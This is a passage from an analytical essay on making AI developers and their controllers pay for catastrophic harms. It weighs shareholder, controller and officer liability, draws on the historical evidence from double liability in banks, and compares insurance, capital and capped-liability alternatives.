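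By 3 December, Character.AI was seeking approval for two sales totalling $44.7 million, and state attorneys general had asked the court to delay the sale hearing (Geoghegan 2026, in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). If the company's liabilities are near the top of its estimated range, the sales would cover less than half of them, though it may have other assets. Google may also be competing with victims for the money, because it is the largest unsecured creditor, with a claim of about $4.2 million (Heute 2026, in *KI-Chatbot-Firma Character AI ist pleite*).

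Disney, which has offered $20 million for a licence to the technology, wants the court to protect it from claims over Character Technologies' past conduct. That protection would not cover harm done by products Disney builds itself. Kentucky and Pennsylvania are also suing Character. Its bankruptcy may not stop them from obtaining court orders against dangerous practices, but they generally could not collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy.

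### Charging shareholders who could control the company

Mendelson would make any shareholder with the "capacity to control" a company liable for the whole shortfall. Several such shareholders would be jointly and severally liable. A majority shareholder would always qualify. For smaller holdings, courts would decide on the facts, helped by existing rules of thumb that treat 20 or 25 per cent of the votes as a sign of control. A shareholder with 36 per cent would normally owe nothing if someone else held the other 64 per cent.

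A shareholder who could control the company but chose not to would still be liable. This would remove the incentive parent companies might have under direct liability to ignore a subsidiary's dangers. Dow Chemical and Corning would both have been liable for Dow Corning's shortfall, whether or not they had tested silicone.

Passive shareholders would keep their limited liability. A pension fund with 8 per cent of the shares would owe nothing even if its votes once decided who became a director. Mendelson argues that small investors would have to spend too much to learn about a company's dangers and could do little about them. Victims would also find them expensive to pursue.

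Controlling shareholders can also gain more from a company than their share of its profits, for example through tax savings or cheaper supplies for their other businesses. Suppose a parent owns 60 per cent of a subsidiary that is considering a risky project. The project would add $100 million to the subsidiary's value and save the parent another $30 million, but would leave victims with an average of $140 million in unpaid damages. Under pro rata liability, the parent would gain $90 million and owe $84 million on average, so it would approve a project that makes society $10 million poorer. Under Mendelson's rule, it would owe the whole $140 million, so it would reject the project.

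Mendelson's rule can also stop projects worth undertaking. If the unpaid damages averaged $110 million, the project would make society $20 million richer, but the parent would still reject it. Her answer is insurance. If the subsidiary could insure the risk for $110 million, the parent would bear only 60 per cent of the premium, or $66 million, and would go ahead. But with insurance the parent would also go ahead with the harmful project, because it would bear only $84 million of the $140 million premium. Insurers also could not cover the largest AI disasters.

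Some scholars support narrower forms of shareholder liability. Lo (2025), in *Liabilities of Controlling Shareholders for a Company's Torts*, would hold controlling shareholders liable only for torts that injure or kill people, so they would not be liable for a cyberattack that did only financial damage. Crowe (2024), in *Does Control Make a Difference?*, finds that moral arguments for shareholder liability justify holding some shareholders liable but do not justify a general pro rata rule.

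### LoPucki's Controller Liability Statute

LoPucki builds on Mendelson's proposal but would hold liable whoever actually controls the company, including people who own no shares. The law would apply to any company doing business in the United States. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit against the controller instead of thousands against shareholders.

The statute would hold liable whoever controlled the company when it did wrong, even if the harm came later. If a founder controlled an AI developer when it carelessly released a model in March, then sold control in June, the founder would owe the shortfall from an attack in September. In the Character Technologies case, Shazeer and de Freitas could be liable if they controlled the company when it wrongfully designed its chatbots, even though they left for Google in 2024. Google would be liable only if victims showed that it controlled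 the company. Its licence and its hiring of the founders would not make it liable on their own.

Foreign controllers would have to accept the authority of American courts before their companies could do business in the United States. The country would exclude anyone who failed to pay a judgment, and LoPucki would also impose diplomatic sanctions on countries that shielded them. Because only the controller would be liable, selling ordinary shares to investors beyond the courts' reach would no longer help avoid liability, which answers much of Grundfest's objection.

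Exclusion is a strong threat only if the controller would lose more by being excluded than by paying. Suppose a foreign investor expects its other American businesses to earn profits worth $40 billion. It would probably pay a $30 billion judgment to keep them, but might abandon them if it owed $75 billion. A founder who had already lost everything could not pay under any threat, though the prospect of exclusion might have made them more careful beforehand.

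### Charging top officers

Glynn expects investors to restructure their companies or keep their stakes just small enough to escape Mendelson's rule. He would instead make the highest-ranking officers pay for a company's torts, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. Every company has at least one person running it, and that person can monitor risks, buy insurance and refuse dangerous projects. Glynn thinks courts could adopt this rule without new legislation by extending the principle that employers are liable for their employees' torts.

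Other scholars have rejected officer liability because it could make managers too cautious. Glynn replies that well-paid executives who move easily between companies are less afraid of risk than earlier managers were, and that bonuses linked to the share price encourage them to take risks.

For a catastrophe, the more serious weakness is that an officer becomes judgment-proof at a small fraction of the damages. Suppose a chief executive has $20 million of shares in an AI developer and $30 million of other wealth. A disaster would cost them $20 million today and $50 million under officer liability. The extra $30 million matters a lot to the executive, but it would be the same whether the victims were owed another $1 billion or another $1 trillion. The company might also have to pay much more to hire anyone for the job.

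In September 2026, a contributor to an online forum proposed a harsher idea, the "unlimited liability corporation". Legislators could impose this status on an AI company to punish past conduct, exposing its executives, and perhaps its employees and shareholders, to the loss of everything they owned. The contributor mainly wanted executives to imagine that such a law could exist. A reader objected that the proposal resembled a bill of attainder, a law that declares particular people guilty and punishes them without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. A general rule like LoPucki's, passed before any disaster, would not single out a company.

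### Who controls the frontier developers

Mendelson's and LoPucki's tests would often identify the same people at the large developers, but not always.

| Developer | Most likely controller | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The seven founders, through their company | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | The non-profit foundation | Sam Altman, under LoPucki's test |
| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk |
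| Google DeepMind | Google and Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | None obvious |

Meta is the simplest case because Zuckerberg casts most of the votes. If Meta caused a $300 billion shortfall, he would owe about $42 billion under pro rata liability and the whole $300 billion under either control rule. He would owe nothing under any of these rules if Meta could pay the damages itself. In August 2026, for example, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

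Control liability would help victims most when a rich parent company owned the developer. If Google placed DeepMind's riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, victims could still collect from Google and Alphabet. Similarly, SpaceX could not escape a claim by letting a separate xAI subsidiary fail. If the parent could not pay either, victims could seek payment from the people who controlled it.

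OpenAI's foundation appoints the directors, so it would probably be the controller under Mendelson's test. That would help protect a large investor such as Microsoft, which could argue that someone else was in charge. Altman would be harder to classify. Mendelson excludes chief executives who hold only a small stake as an incentive, but LoPucki's test has no such exception. The board used its formal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within five days. A court could reasonably treat that as evidence that he had more control than the board.

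At Anthropic, the founders' company holds 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, but the trust elects most of the directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the stock exchange classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power. Mendelson's test could therefore apply to both the founders' company and the trust. Under LoPucki's test, victims might argue that the founders really make the decisions. Their argument would be stronger because the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

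The founders' company would be of no use to victims seeking compensation if its only asset were the special voting share, so a workable law would have to reach the founders themselves. Each has one vote in the company, according to Financial Express. None of them controls it alone, but Mendelson would treat shareholders who regularly act together as having control. The trustees would be poor candidates for liability because they have no financial stake in Anthropic. Sensible people might refuse a job that put their savings at risk for no share of the profits.

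### Whether the controllers could pay

Anthropic's founders could pay very little of the $1.5 trillion shortfall in the earlier example. Financial Express reports that each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the November offering. At the final price, each founder's sale would have raised about $280 million. Even if each of the seven founders had $2 billion outside Anthropic, together they could pay $14 billion, less than 1 per cent of the shortfall.

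Pro rata liability would bring in much more. Amazon and Google would together owe about $427 billion, and both might be able to pay. Under a control rule they would probably owe nothing, because their shares carry no votes. Their contracts give them influence over Anthropic, but LoPucki's rule would apply only if that influence amounted to control.

OpenAI's foundation would be in a similar position to Anthropic's founders. It would owe the whole $1.5 trillion instead of $375 billion, but if most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, the disaster would destroy most of the wealth it would need to pay. Musk and Zuckerberg have large fortunes, but these also depend heavily on the companies they control.

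Personal liability can still make controllers more careful, even if it raises little for victims. Suppose a controller owns a fraction s of a company worth V and has W of other wealth, less than the shortfall. The company spends x on care, so the controller bears only sx of the cost. A disaster with probability p(x) costs the controller sV + W. The controller therefore minimises

sx + p(x)(sV + W).

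Dividing by s gives

x + p(x)(V + W/s).

The controller acts like a sole owner with V + W/s to lose. If they own 10 per cent of the company, each extra dollar of personal wealth at risk has the same effect as another $10 of company value, because other shareholders pay 90 per cent of the cost of care. The table applies this to the earlier hypothetical developer with $500 billion of assets and a possible $5 trillion disaster.

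| Controller's other wealth | Amount effectively at stake | Yearly spending on care | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 billion | $16.1 billion | 2% |
| $50 billion | $1 trillion | $23.0 billion | 1% |
| $450 billion | $5 trillion | $39.1 billion | 0.2% |
| $4.5 trillion | $45.5 trillion | $61.2 billion | 0.02% |

The efficient amount to spend on care is $39.1 billion, which is what a controller with $450 billion of other wealth would spend. A controller who could pay the whole shortfall would overspend by $22 billion a year. Mendelson worries about this excessive caution, but few controllers are rich enough for it to arise when the potential disaster is this large.

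If Anthropic's founders were personally liable, $14 billion of other wealth would add about 9 per cent to the $150 billion of shares they already stand to lose. On the same curve, this would reduce the risk of disaster by about 9 per cent. The Straits Times reports that the founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares to charity, and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that their special voting power does not depend on how many shares they own. If they gave those shares away but kept the $14 billion, personal liability would reduce the risk by about a third. But they could also give away the $14 billion and stay in control, leaving almost nothing for victims to collect.

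### Whether investors would give up influence

Investors near the threshold for control might sell some of their shares or give up board seats. Glynn fears that companies would then lose large shareholders who keep managers honest. Mendelson thinks most controlling shareholders would stay because control is so valuable. Some might even buy more shares, since this adds no liability for someone who already owes the whole shortfall.

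Lenders have faced similar uncertainty. In 1990, a federal appeals court said that a lender with the "capacity to influence" a borrower's handling of hazardous waste could have to pay for the cleanup. Banks protested that ordinary loan terms might make them liable, and Congress changed the law in 1996. Mendelson points out that her rule is narrower because it requires a consistent power to control the company through ownership. LoPucki would include people who own no shares, which could make cloud companies and lenders more nervous.

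An investor's fear of liability would matter most if it stopped them from demanding precautions. In the earlier example, skipping a safety test raises Anthropic's yearly risk of disaster from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Amazon could lose $159 billion of shares in a disaster, so making Anthropic run the test would save Amazon about $159 million a year on average. But if a court might treat that pressure as control, Amazon could owe the $1.5 trillion shortfall if a disaster happened despite the test. Amazon would expect to lose money by pressing for the test if it thought the chance of that ruling was more than about one in ten. Legislators could avoid this by stating that a demand for safety testing is not evidence of control.

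A control rule would give passive investors, such as pension funds and small investors, no new reason to care about the test, because they could still lose only their shares. If news broke that Anthropic had skipped the test, its share price would fall no further than it would today, whereas pro rata liability would more than double the fall. Anthropic could therefore keep selling new shares at a price that didn't reflect the damages it might leave unpaid, unless its founders' fear of personal ruin changed what it did with the money.

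## What happened where shareholders were liable for more than their stake

Shareholders in most American banks were liable for more than their stake until the 1930s. Under a rule called double liability, if a failed bank's assets did not cover its debts, the receiver who wound it up could charge each shareholder a further sum, up to the face value of their shares. For example, if a bank with 1,000 shares, each with a face value of $100, failed with debts $60,000 greater than its assets, its shareholders owed $60 a share. If the gap was $300,000, they owed $100 a share, and the bank's creditors, mostly depositors, lost the other $200,000.

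Each shareholder was liable only in proportion to their own shares, as in Hansmann and Kraakman's pro rata proposal. But this liability was capped, and it mainly protected people who had chosen to deal with the bank.

Federal law imposed double liability on national banks, and each state made its own rule for the banks it chartered. *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013) counts 31 states with double liability in 1910. Colorado had triple liability and California had unlimited liability. Several states adopted double liability after a banking panic in 1907, and Idaho's supreme court struck it down in 1923. Because the rules differed between states and over time, economists can compare banks whose owners had different amounts to lose.

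### Whether liable owners took less risk

Mitchener and Richardson compare state-chartered banks under the two rules from 1910 to 1955. They use the national banks in each state to allow for local conditions, because a farming state might have had cautious banks for reasons unrelated to liability. National banks followed the same federal rules in every state and served the same local economy as the state-chartered banks there.

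| Measure | Typical level in the 1920s | Difference under double liability |
|---|---|---|
| Assets held for each dollar of owners' money | about $7 | about $0.50 lower |
| Retained profits as a share of loans | about 10% | 0.7 percentage points higher |
| Owners' money as a share of loans | about 20% | 1.7 percentage points higher |

Double liability could double what a shareholder lost, but the differences in banks' balance sheets were moderate. Without it, a bank with $50,000 of its owners' money would typically have held about $350,000 of loans and other assets. Under double liability it held about $25,000 less, and it could lose a slightly larger fraction of its loans before it became insolvent.

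The main difficulty is that most states ended double liability in the 1930s as part of a larger reform. At least 15 states lifted it only for banks that joined the new federal deposit insurance scheme, and at least 12 required banks to build up larger reserves first. Insured depositors have less reason to worry about a bank's loans, so insurance may itself encourage banks to take risks. Mitchener and Richardson find that banks with limited liability took on more risk particularly in the states that required them to join the scheme. Some of the difference they attribute to liability may therefore come from insurance.

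National banks also became a less useful comparison in July 1937, when they too could drop double liability. About a dozen states timed their own repeals to coincide with that change. Because the data are state averages, they cannot show whether existing banks took more risks after repeal or people more willing to take risks opened new ones.

Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, uses data from 1900 to 1915, before the reforms of the 1930s could affect the results. Banks whose shareholders faced stricter liability held a smaller proportion of risky assets, and the values of their assets and shares fluctuated less. They were also less likely to buy additional risky assets after their net worth fell.

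That last result matters because a nearly insolvent company has the strongest reason to gamble. Suppose a bank has only $10,000 of its owners' money left and can make a loan with an even chance of gaining $50,000 or losing $60,000. The loan loses $5,000 on average. But with limited liability, the owners gain $50,000 or lose $10,000, so they gain $20,000 on average and make the loan. If they were liable for up to another $100,000, they would bear the whole $60,000 loss and would not make the loan.

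Stricter liability also seems to have discouraged people from opening banks. Mitchener and Richardson report that Esty found fewer new banks as liability increased across four states between 1900 and 1919. Four states are too few to rule out other explanations, and the number of new banks does not show whether liability kept out reckless owners or useful competitors.

Two other studies reached similar conclusions. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) compares American banks under double and ordinary limited liability before the Great Depression. Double liability appears to have reduced risk-taking, but it did not guarantee stability when many banks were in trouble at once. *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* finds that between 1878 and 1912, British banks whose shareholders could owe more also appear to have taken less risk.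 The British result is harder to interpret if the banks set their shareholders' liability themselves, because cautious bankers may have chosen higher liability.

A similar doubt applies to the American studies, because a state that disliked risky banking might both adopt double liability and supervise its banks strictly. The studies could also understate how much more cautious double liability made owners. Depositors who knew that shareholders' own wealth backed a bank may have watched its loans less closely, offsetting some of the owners' extra caution, and a comparison of banks measures only the combined effect.

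Still, the studies agree on the direction of the effect, though they cover different periods and two countries. They are fairly good evidence that liability made bank owners more careful, but weaker evidence of how much.

### What receivers collected

Shareholders of failed national banks paid about half of what receivers charged them. Tufts and Tufts (2021), in *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks*, report that receivers levied $181 million and collected $95 million, or 52 per cent. Carney cites a similar figure, 50.8 per cent, from the law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, who regarded it as a success because many of the shareholders who didn't pay were probably insolvent.

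The creditors of failed national banks proved claims of $942.9 million and received $593.3 million, so they lost about $350 million. If all of the roughly $95 million from shareholders reached them, they would have lost about $445 million without it, and shareholders covered roughly a fifth of what the banks could not pay. According to Mitchener and Richardson, Macey and Miller put the amount recovered from shareholders by 1934 at $68.4 million, or 28.3 per cent of creditors' losses. The totals probably differ because Tufts and Tufts use accounts published in 1939, when receivers had finished with more banks.

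Shareholders paid 52 per cent of the charge on average, but the share varied widely between banks. In a tenth of the receiverships where shareholders faced a charge, they paid less than 18 per cent of it, and in another tenth they paid more than 85 per cent. Receivers collected 85 per cent in Delaware, but 25 per cent in Nevada and 16 per cent in the District of Columbia. They generally collected a smaller share west of the Mississippi, except in Utah and California.

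Receivers encountered several of the avoidance tactics that Grundfest later predicted. Some insiders "sold" shares to associates who could not pay, while remaining the real owners. Others held shares through a holding company. Courts held the holding company's own shareholders liable, and generally did the same to people whom the bank's records still listed as owners. They also refused to let shareholders subtract their deposits in the failed bank from what they owed. A person with $100 of shares and a $100 deposit had to pay $100 on the shares, then wait with the other depositors for whatever the bank could repay.

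Congress declared shareholders liable in the 1860s but left the method of enforcement for later, so it took a great deal of litigation to settle questions about enforcement. Mitchener and Richardson count more than 50 Supreme Court rulings upholding double liability, and hundreds more in state and local courts.

Owners could also escape the charge honestly, by closing a weak bank while it could still repay all its creditors. Managers often held many of the shares and were likely to see trouble before anyone else. Of the 14,394 national banks chartered by 1937, 5,907 had closed voluntarily. Tufts and Tufts report that researchers have taken this as evidence that double liability prevented many failures. It may have, but the count does not show how many of these banks would have closed anyway under limited liability. Some owners presumably closed because banking was unprofitable or they wanted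 to retire.

### Why legislators gave up double liability

Double liability was least useful to depositors during the Depression, when they needed it most, because many shareholders were in financial trouble themselves and could not pay. Deposit insurance could repay depositors whether or not the shareholders had any money.

Ownership had also changed. Mitchener and Richardson explain that bank officers sat on the board and had to own shares, so the people making loans often had a good deal of their own money at risk. In Iowa, each director of a state bank with more than $50,000 of capital had to hold 5 per cent of its shares. During the boom of the 1920s, many people with no connection to a bank's managers bought its shares, and others inherited them. These shareholders could do little to stop bad loans, but they received the same bills as the directors.

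Banks that survived the crisis needed new capital, but investors were reluctant to provide it because they might have to pay more if the bank failed. In 1933, Congress removed double liability from newly issued national bank shares. In 1935, it let the banks end double liability for existing shares from July 1937. Congress also required national banks to keep a tenth of their profits each year until their reserves equalled the face value of their ordinary shares. This gave creditors about as much extra protection as double liability had, but in money the bank already held.

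Wilson and Kane (1996), in *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders*, argue that the interests of shareholders and creditors can explain both why double liability lasted so long and why it ended. A bank could attract deposits more cheaply if its owners shared liability for its debts, so the owners got something in return for the risk. Deposit insurance removed most of that benefit. By 1953, all but 25 of almost 5,000 national banks had chosen to end double liability.

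### Companies with unlimited liability

In some companies, there was no limit on what shareholders could owe. Scotland had both limited and unlimited liability banks in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Carney cites one study in which the limited banks were on average ten times as large, and all the unlimited banks chose limited liability once the law allowed it. This suggests that unlimited liability made it harder to raise money from many investors.

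But another study Carney cites, by Lewis Evans and Neil Quigley, found that unlimited-liability banks held most of Scotland's banking assets. Their depositors received a list of shareholders instead of information about the bank's loans, so they relied on the owners' wealth. Shareholders in these banks earned higher returns, as one would expect if they bore more risk.

The unlimited banks also had less capital per pound of assets than the limited ones, the reverse of what Mitchener and Richardson found for double liability in America. The two findings may be compatible, because if rich owners must pay a bank's debts anyway, depositors don't need them to put in as much money beforehand. Low capital is therefore weak evidence of recklessness when the owners are fully liable.

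American Express provides the best evidence that the shares of a large company can trade normally without limited liability. It had pro rata liability until 1965 and as many as 25,000 shareholders, only one of whom owned 10 per cent. According to Carney, Peter Grossman found in a 1995 study that the shares were easy to buy and sell and that their prices followed no unusual pattern. Easterbrook and Fischel's warnings about share trading under joint and several liability evidently did not apply to American Express.

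The case provides much less evidence about dangerous companies. American Express mainly sold travellers' cheques and credit cards, which were unlikely to injure thousands of strangers. In 1963 it faced claims for more than twice its net assets because it had certified stocks of soybean oil, but investors may never have considered that risk when they bought their shares. The company adopted limited liability two years later, though Carney considers it unclear how much the lawsuit influenced that decision.

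Until 1931, California held shareholders in ordinary companies liable for a pro rata share of company debts. If shareholders had expected to pay much under this rule, its repeal should have raised share prices. According to Schley's *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?* (2020), Mark Weinstein looked for such a rise in data from 1928 to 1931 and found none. Schley concludes that companies had not been able to use limited liability to shift costs onto others. Simkovic reports that Weinstein also found little evidence that shareholders gained when American Express changed its liability rule.

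The California result has at least two other explanations. One is that most companies' debts may have been to lenders and suppliers, who could charge more once they lost their claim on shareholders. These higher charges would have offset what shareholders gained from limited liability, leaving share prices roughly unchanged. This could happen even if limited liability was a large subsidy to the few companies that endangered strangers.

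The gain may also have been too small to notice. In the earlier Anthropic example, a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of a charge larger than the share price lowers the price by just under 3 per cent, and a risk a tenth as large would lower it by about 0.3 per cent. A change that small would be hard to detect in a period that included the crash of 1929. Simkovic warns that the two studies may not apply to modern companies that could owe much larger damages for injuries.

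Together, the two cases weaken the claim that shareholder liability would destroy the stock market. They do not show whether liability would make a dangerous company safer, because neither study measured accidents.

### Small firms in hazardous trades

Most evidence from modern industry concerns the opposite case, where companies faced more lawsuits while shareholders' liability stayed limited. A 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins compared the growth of small firms in hazardous trades with the general trend in American industry. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, a "very large proportion" of the new firms were formed mainly to avoid liability.

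A count of firms is not enough to support that description. Other changes in the same period, such as environmental rules that were less strict for small firms, could have had a similar effect.

Hansmann and Kraakman supplement the study with M. Lange's survey of company strategies. Tobacco and hazardous waste companies mainly put dangerous work into subsidiaries, and some publicly admitted wanting to escape injury claims. Chemical companies, and later oil shippers, more often split up or shrank. The public admissions are better evidence of motive than the number of firms, but only for the companies that made them.

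Even if the study is right about the motive, it is compatible with two different policy conclusions. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that injury lawsuits may be a poor way to control hazardous industries, since owners can avoid paying. Hansmann and Kraakman concluded instead that legislators should reconsider limited liability, because it makes avoidance so easy. If shareholders could also avoid paying under a rule that made them liable for more than their stake, as Grundfest expects, Ringleb and Wiggins would be closer to the truth.

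### How much harm goes unpaid

Simkovic and Schley disagree about whether limited liability leaves enough victims unpaid to matter. Simkovic estimated that American businesses imposed $4.3 trillion of costs on other people in 2017, a figure that LoPucki uses and that suggests an enormous problem. Simkovic reached it by taking the accountant Ralph Estes's estimate of $2.618 trillion for 1994 and adjusting it for inflation.

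Estes added together estimates from many separate studies. The largest items that Simkovic lists are:

- $1.2 trillion from price-fixing, monopolies and deceptive advertising
- $274.7 billion from deaths due to cancer caught at work
- $225.9 billion from illness caused by air pollution

Simkovic acknowledges that the studies used different methods and that monopoly prices may not belong in the total. Without the $1.2 trillion for monopoly prices, the 2017 figure would be about $2.3 trillion.

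Estes measured harm rather than unpaid damages, which is a larger problem for the debate about shareholders. Suppose a profitable factory legally emits smoke that does $10 million of harm to its neighbours' health. Estes would count the $10 million. But making the factory's shareholders liable for its debts would change nothing if the neighbours have no legal claim, or if they have one and the factory pays it in full. Estes also included businesses that were not companies, whose owners may already have been personally liable.

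Simkovic mentions a second estimate, from 1999, of about $900 billion in 2017 prices. It covers cigarettes, unsafe vehicles, workplace injuries and workplace cancer. The figure for workplace cancer is again exactly $274.7 billion, so almost half of the second estimate's total seems to come from a source that the first also used. The second estimate is therefore only partly independent support.

Schley argues that if limited liability were so dangerous, there should be many victims whom companies had failed to compensate, and says such examples are absent. Schley attributes this to lenders, insurers, directors and officers, who all have their own reasons to keep a company solvent, which also protects anyone it might injure.

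Schley's article does not report a search of court and bankruptcy records for unpaid claims, so its lack of examples is not good evidence that such claims are rare. The 2013 fertilizer explosion in Texas is at least one likely example. Character Technologies may become another if its sale raises less than the company owes.

Many unpaid victims would also be missing from a list of court awards. A lawyer is unlikely to spend years suing a company that cannot pay. Simkovic points out that victims may accept less, or drop a claim, merely because a large award would bankrupt the company. If someone with a $5 million injury settles for the $1 million covered by the company's insurance, the records show a settled case with no unpaid judgment. Owners can also sell a company's assets, share out the money and dissolve the company before a victim's illness appears.

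Neither side has measured the average shortfall, which is what limited liability costs victims. Measuring it would require estimating what companies legally owed for injuries, including in cases that victims settled cheaply or never brought, and subtracting what victims received. The true figure could be far below $4.3 trillion and still be large. Past totals would be of little help for AI disasters, since the shortfall from a single one could exceed many years of ordinary shortfalls.

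### From banks to AI developers

The bank studies support a basic assumption behind shareholder liability, that owners take fewer risks when they have more of their own money to lose. They are most relevant to people who both own and run a company, as many of the bankers did. Anthropic's founders resemble those bankers more closely than an index fund does. The studies are much weaker evidence that passive shareholders would restrain managers.

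Liability is unlikely to affect AI developers as much as it affected banks. A banker could respond to liability by making fewer loans or keeping more cash, and shareholders could see the result in the accounts. An AI developer may not know how much a safety test reduces the risk of a disaster, and shareholders could not tell from its accounts whether it had run the test. Liability might therefore change a developer's behavior less, or lead it to spend money on precautions that look impressive but do little.

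Banks also failed often enough for people to learn from experience. Tufts and Tufts studied 2,699 failed national banks over about 70 years, or nearly 40 a year. Shareholders could see what happened to the owners of other banks, and courts had many chances to close loopholes. The first charge on shareholders after an AI disaster might be the largest that any court had ever tried to collect, with no earlier case to follow.

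Even a generous form of double liability would leave victims with most of the loss from such a disaster. American companies now commonly give their shares a face value of a fraction of a cent, so the old formula, which was based on face value, would add almost nothing. A more generous rule could make shareholders liable for as much again as their company was worth. Under limited liability, the hypothetical developer with $500 billion of assets and a possible $5 trillion disaster spends $16.1 billion a year on care, which leaves a 2 per cent yearly risk of disaster. If shareholders expected to pay 52 per cent of the extra $500 billion, they would have $760 billion at stake, so yearly spending would rise to $20.3 billion and the risk would fall to about 1.3 per cent. After a disaster, however, victims would collect only $260 billion of the $4.5 trillion shortfall, or about 6 per cent.

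An uncapped charge on shareholders would reduce the risk much further, even if victims collected only half of it. But the banking record does not show that receivers could collect half of so large a sum, because bank shareholders owed at most the face value of their shares, while AI shareholders could owe several times what they had invested. Some AI shareholders, though, such as Amazon and Google, could pay far more than any shareholder in a small-town bank could have.

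Bankers could often see losses building up and close the bank in time to repay everyone. An AI developer might get no such warning between releasing a model and a disaster. Liability could still lead the developer to withdraw a model after a near miss, which is probably the closest equivalent to closing a weak bank early.

AI developers have little commercial reason to volunteer for more liability, because their future victims mostly cannot reward them for it as depositors could reward a bank's owners. Developers would also have a strong reason to lobby against a law that imposed it.

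Shareholders might win relief from extra liability after a disaster as well as before one. Congress ended double liability for bank shareholders during a banking crisis, partly because the banks needed new investors. If the government wanted to keep the surviving AI developers in business after an AI disaster, their shareholders could ask for the same relief. Investors who expected this relief would pay nearly as much for a dangerous developer's shares as they do today.

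## Other ways to make developers bear the uncovered loss

Legislators could keep limited liability and still try to make developers take account of damage they could not pay for. The hypothetical developer with $500 billion of assets and a possible $5 trillion disaster spends $16.1 billion a year on care instead of the efficient $39.1 billion, so its yearly risk of disaster is 2 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. A good alternative to shareholder liability would make the developer consider most of the $4.5 trillion shortfall when deciding how much to spend on care, and would ensure that someone could pay the victims after a disaster. Some proposals achieve only one of these aims.

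### Compulsory insurance and capital

A law could require the developer to insure against the shortfall. If the insurer lowered the premium whenever the developer became safer, the developer would save money by taking care. Cover for the full $4.5 trillion would cost at least $90 billion a year at a 2 per cent risk and $9 billion at 0.2 per cent, so the developer would choose the efficient level of care.

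However, insurers could supply only about $20 billion of cover. With that much cover, the developer would spend $16.5 billion on care and the risk would fall to 1.92 per cent. Victims would still receive no compensation for more than 99 per cent of the shortfall.

Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the premium did not depend on care, the developer would have little financial reason to prevent accidents costing less than $20 billion, though it would still want to avoid losing its $500 billion in a larger one. Trout argues in the 2025 article that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections and safety demands outweigh this effect. Trout recommends a narrow law requiring a few major developers to insure the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a mutual,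 an insurer owned by its policyholders. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, which would add neither outside money nor an outside inspector. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and might gain from such a law.

If five developers each put $50 billion into a mutual, it would have $250 billion, more than ten times what commercial insurers could offer but only a twentieth of the possible damage.

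A capital rule would make the developer hold more assets. If shareholders put in another $300 billion and the developer kept it in government bonds, the owners would have $800 billion to lose. Spending on care would rise to $20.8 billion a year and the risk would fall to 1.25 per cent, and no insurer would have to judge the developer's safety. Victims would get the full benefit only if the law stopped lenders and suppliers from claiming the bonds. Simkovic objects that minimum asset requirements reduce competition, and a requirement this large would keep almost every company out of the market. Removing the shortfall would take $4.5 trillion, about 20 times Anthropic's cash.

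### Strict but capped liability

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying the liability and insurance rules for American nuclear power. A developer would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would owe victims damages, up to a cap, and it would have to buy insurance. Capping liability and placing it on the developer alone would limit how much insurers could lose on one event, which should make them willing to offer more cover.

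Bankruptcy already caps what a developer can pay, so Trout wants the legal cap on liability to be well above that amount, with insurance covering the difference. If the hypothetical developer had a $1 trillion cap and insured the upper half at a premium that reflected how much care it took, it would spend $23 billion a year on care and the risk would fall to 1 per cent. This would require $500 billion of insurance, which nobody can supply today.

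If a cap on liability is too low, developers take less care. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which a higher cap would probably make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care. In 2024 that was far more than any AI start-up could pay, but Anthropic now has about $230 billion in cash. If the hypothetical developer could lose at most $200 billion and then stay in business, it would cut its spending on care to $6.9 billion, and the risk would rise to 5 per cent.

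Trout's claim about care also matters for shareholder liability. If spending on care hardly responds to losses beyond $200 billion, making shareholders pay a $4.5 trillion shortfall would mainly shrink the industry. But on the curve used here, spending on care rises almost sixfold when the amount at stake goes from $200 billion to $5 trillion. Nobody has measured how AI developers would respond.

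The nuclear industry provides some evidence that insurers can improve safety. Its liability insurers pool their money in a single organisation, American Nuclear Insurers, which sends engineers to inspect plants and recommend changes. Trout expects a single AI insurer to pay for safety research too, because competing insurers would be reluctant to fund work their rivals could use for free.

For losses that insurers cannot cover, Trout envisages government reinsurance or a government promise to pay. Either would compensate victims, but neither would make the developer more careful unless the government charged for the risk. The promise could even make the developer less careful if it protected the company as well as its victims. If a government let the owners keep $300 billion of the business after a disaster to keep AI services running for customers, the owners would again have only $200 billion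 to lose.

### Damages for near misses

In Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages to make AI developers pay for the risk of disasters that would bankrupt them. Courts would impose the damages before such a disaster happened, when a smaller accident showed that a far worse one could have happened. The developer would pay them on top of compensating the victims of the smaller accident. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for the amount developers expect to pay to roughly equal the harm they expect to cause.

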